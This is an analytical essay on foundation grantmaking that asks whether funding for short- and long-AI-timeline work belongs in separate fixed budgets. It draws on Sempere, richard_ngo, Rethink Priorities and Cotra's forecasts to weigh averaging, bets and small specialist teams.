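A separate budget might also encourage everyone outside it to ignore AI timelines. Chris_Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders outside catastrophic risk should do more to prepare for powerful AI. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to animal protein, is about 70% confident in some version of this claim. If it is right, the estimates for every cause should take timelines into account.

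Averaging can mislead, as richard_ngo (2022) shows in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* with an example about applying to university. One adviser thinks you will probably get in and regret it, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance. Neither would urge you to put much effort into applying. If you average their views on admission and on enjoyment separately, you get a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, which is more optimistic than either adviser's view.

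The same thing can happen with AI safety. Suppose Nora gives a research programme a 50% chance of being in time, but expects it to do only one unit of good because the work would be rushed. Felix gives it a 5% chance and expects ten units. Both therefore value the programme at half a unit. Averaging the chances and the benefits separately gives 27.5% of 5.5 units, or about 1.5, which is three times either person's estimate. The foundation can avoid this by averaging only their final estimates, which is possible here because Nora and Felix measure good in the same units.

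### Sempere's two years

Sempere criticised a simple form of worldview diversification in which every cause gets the same sum each year. He imagined one cause that produces "greens" and another that produces "reds". If a funder buys 10 greens when the same money would have bought 2 reds, it must value a green at more than 0.2 reds. If it also buys 3 reds when it could have bought 5 greens, it must value a green at less than 0.6 reds. These choices are consistent.

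The next year is a poor one for green and a good one for red. Suppose the funder's fixed budgets lead it to buy 2 greens with money that would have bought 6 reds. It is now acting as if a green were worth more than 3 reds, which contradicts its choices the year before. Moving that sum from red to green in the first year would have gained 5 greens and lost 3 reds, and moving the same sum from green to red in the second would have gained 6 reds and lost 2 greens. Over the two years, the funder would have had 3 more greens and 3 more reds.

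Sempere thought Open Philanthropy had made this mistake because each of its buckets had its own benchmark. He conceded that the estimates he wanted instead were very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work, but guessed that better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

In the comments on Sempere's post, richard_ngo replied that a funder with a single cause has the same problem if it spends the same amount every year, so the problem doesn't come from having several worldviews. Such a funder can solve it by saving in years when opportunities are poor and borrowing in years when they are good. Sempere accepted this, but still disliked a scheme in which a salmon might count for 0.01% of a human in one year and 10% in another.

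The reply works for Open Philanthropy, whose buckets could save money for later, but it works much less well for a short-timeline budget. Money that Nora saves for ten years is worth nothing to her projects if transformative AI arrives in five. In a year when she has few good opportunities, it makes more sense for her to lend money to Felix than to save it. A fixed yearly sum would also have prevented a change like the tripling of technical safety grants in 2025.

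Another commenter, MichaelStJules, defended separate budgets by arguing that Sempere's solution needs a common scale, and that people with different moral theories may not have an uncontroversial one. This is a good defence of separate budgets for hens and humans. But Nora and Felix already share a scale, so Sempere's criticism is stronger against timeline budgets than against the worldview budgets he was writing about.

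### Bargains between people who share a goal

Sempere allowed that trades between worldviews might repair the flaw. Philosophers have studied this kind of bargaining, mostly as a way to handle moral uncertainty. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) model a person's decision as a negotiation between parts of the person, each committed to a different moral theory. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations in proportion to one's credence in each theory. They find this intuitively attractive and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, even though no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it.

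Nora and Felix disagree about the date, not about moral theory. Neither gains anything from the other's loss, and each would give up the whole budget if the other turned out to be right. A bargain is useful only if they cannot agree on a forecast.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the deals that worldviews might make after each had received its share of the budget. One kind of deal stops two parties from cancelling out each other's work, as when a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control both give to Oxfam instead. Such deals would achieve little here, because short-timeline and long-timeline projects seldom undo each other.

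A more relevant option is a compromise, in which two parties pool their money for a project that neither likes best. As a rule of thumb, both gain only if each considers the project at least half as good as their own favourite. Diminishing returns raise that threshold. On Karnofsky's curve, twice the money does only 1.23 times the good, so the shared project would have to be about 81% as good. Projects that are useful whenever AI arrives are candidates, but a single estimate would favour them without any negotiation. If the foundation gives each timeline 50% credence, a project that works under only one of them loses half its value in expectation, unlike one that works under both.

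Wagers fit timelines best, because two sides that disagree about the facts can both expect to gain. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, the catastrophic-risk side expects rapid progress in AI and the health side does not. The health side gives the other side some money now and gets back a larger sum if the progress doesn't happen. This would suit Nora, who needs the money early, since money won after AI has transformed the world would be little use to her.

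Such bets can also make separate budgets respond to evidence. Suppose Nora and Felix have $50 million each and disagree about whether AI will pass a certain test next year. She says 80% and he says 20%. Following the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, they each stake $30 million at even odds. If AI passes, Nora ends up with $80 million and Felix with $20 million. This is the same split a foundation would reach if it started with equal confidence in them, updated by Bayes' rule, and divided the $100 million in proportion to its new credences.

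But Felix has lost three-fifths of his budget in a year, so he no longer has the protection a separate budget was meant to give him. If the foundation is happy with that result, it could have updated its forecast without setting up two budgets and a bet. Otherwise, it shouldn't let him bet so much.

The losing side may also fail to repay, either because it has run out of money or because a new emergency seems more important than an old promise. A foundation with one source of funds has an advantage over separate donors because it can enforce the deal, but it still needs to write down what would count as winning. richard_ngo warned Sempere that people with an AI-risk worldview might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing money meant for farm animals, promising to repay it when they became less alarmed. He thought they would have to say in advance what would make them more or less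 alarmed, and that working out those predictions would take a lot of new intellectual work.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

The case for separate budgets is better if the forecast is too weak to follow. Karnofsky feared in 2016 that most of the numbers in a calculation across worldviews would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and Cotra's changing estimates show how much this could matter. Suppose the foundation had used her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to divide the $100 million, with both kinds of project equally valuable:

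- Before her research she guessed 20% or 25%, which would have given short-timeline projects $12–17 million.
- Afterwards she said 12% to 15%, which would have given them $5–8 million.
- In 2022 she said 35%, which would have given them about $29 million.

The budget would have roughly halved and then roughly quadrupled, partly because she had adopted an easier definition of transformative AI. No grantmaker could run a sensible programme with changes that large. A fixed 30% would have been far steadier, and close to the share implied by her 2022 forecast, but only by luck. If progress had stalled, keeping the share at 30% would look like a mistake.

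The foundation could have avoided these swings without a fixed budget, though, by spreading each change over several years, as it planned to do for budgets in general, or by giving less weight to any one forecast. A funder who can't decide whether the right credence is 30% or 60% can use 45%, which gives short-timeline projects 43% of the money. The swings also did less harm than they seem to have done. By the 2022 forecast, spending $5–8 million instead of $29 million would have reduced the expected good by about 4% on Karnofsky's curve.

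This doesn't satisfy someone who distrusts such probabilities altogether, but richard_ngo offers an alternative. When we can't merge two worldviews into a coherent one, he suggests making a separate plan based on each and then combining the plans, perhaps by giving each a share of the budget. He explicitly includes worldviews that differ over facts. Splitting the money needn't sacrifice much good, since on Karnofsky's curve half the budget does 81% as much good as all of it.

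He would set each view's share by how good its advice is, which can differ from how accurate its predictions are. A forecaster who is overconfident about dates may still rank the options correctly. By this standard, someone who urged more technical safety grants in 2022 because they expected AI to arrive by 2027 could deserve a larger budget even if AI arrives in 2035. But advice is harder to score than predictions, because the foundation only sees the results of the advice it takes.

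His approach is meant for views that we can hardly combine. Some disagreements about AI are of this kind. For example, people who expect current methods to lead straight to transformative AI and people who expect them to fail may disagree about what almost every new result means. Many of Open Philanthropy's disagreements were simpler. Cotra and her colleagues gave different probabilities for the same event by the same year, which are easy to average, even if nobody should have much confidence in the average.

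### Whose forecast counted

A separate budget could also protect the foundation from one person's mistake. Each year, Berger had half expected AI progress to slow. If his forecast had set the AI budget, a protected budget for short timelines would have been valuable.

The record doesn't show that separate budgets would have worked better. Under Berger the foundation tried to double its spending on catastrophic risks, and Moskovitz, whose timelines had shortened, wanted that spending to rise. AI already had some protection because it had its own bucket and specialist staff. Separate timeline budgets would have protected some AI projects from others, a much smaller benefit than protecting AI as a whole from a sceptical chief executive.

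Separate budgets wouldn't have protected anything from Tuna and Moskovitz, who could have ended the arrangement whenever they stopped believing in it. In his exchange with richard_ngo, Sempere said he would be surprised if a foundation with a sole funder wanted to forgo gains, and he suspected that its version of worldview diversification was more of a historical accident. The reply was that one person may hold several worldviews. One person may also take several timelines seriously, but it is easier to average two dates than two moralities.

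### A few people instead of a share

The best argument for preparing separately for short timelines is that expertise can't grow as fast as a budget. Open Philanthropy learned this in 2024, when technical AI safety grants fell behind for lack of staff. A protected $30 million would have run into the same shortage. With that money set aside, the foundation might have hired earlier, but it might also have left the money unspent or given it to weaker projects.

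In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who spent enough time on it to give informed feedback. He thought extra staff beyond that generally brought rapidly diminishing returns. This was an early impression from a much smaller organisation, and a team of that size couldn't have handled the AI grants of 2026. But it could have kept a list of projects worth funding if timelines shortened, got to know the people who might run them, and made a few early grants.

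Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, which would have been a good reason to form a small team to plan for short timelines. A team formed that year would have had more than three years of experience by March 2026, when Zabel was still building one. The foundation could have kept the team even in years when its leaders expected progress to slow, and adjusted the size of the team's grants as the forecast changed.
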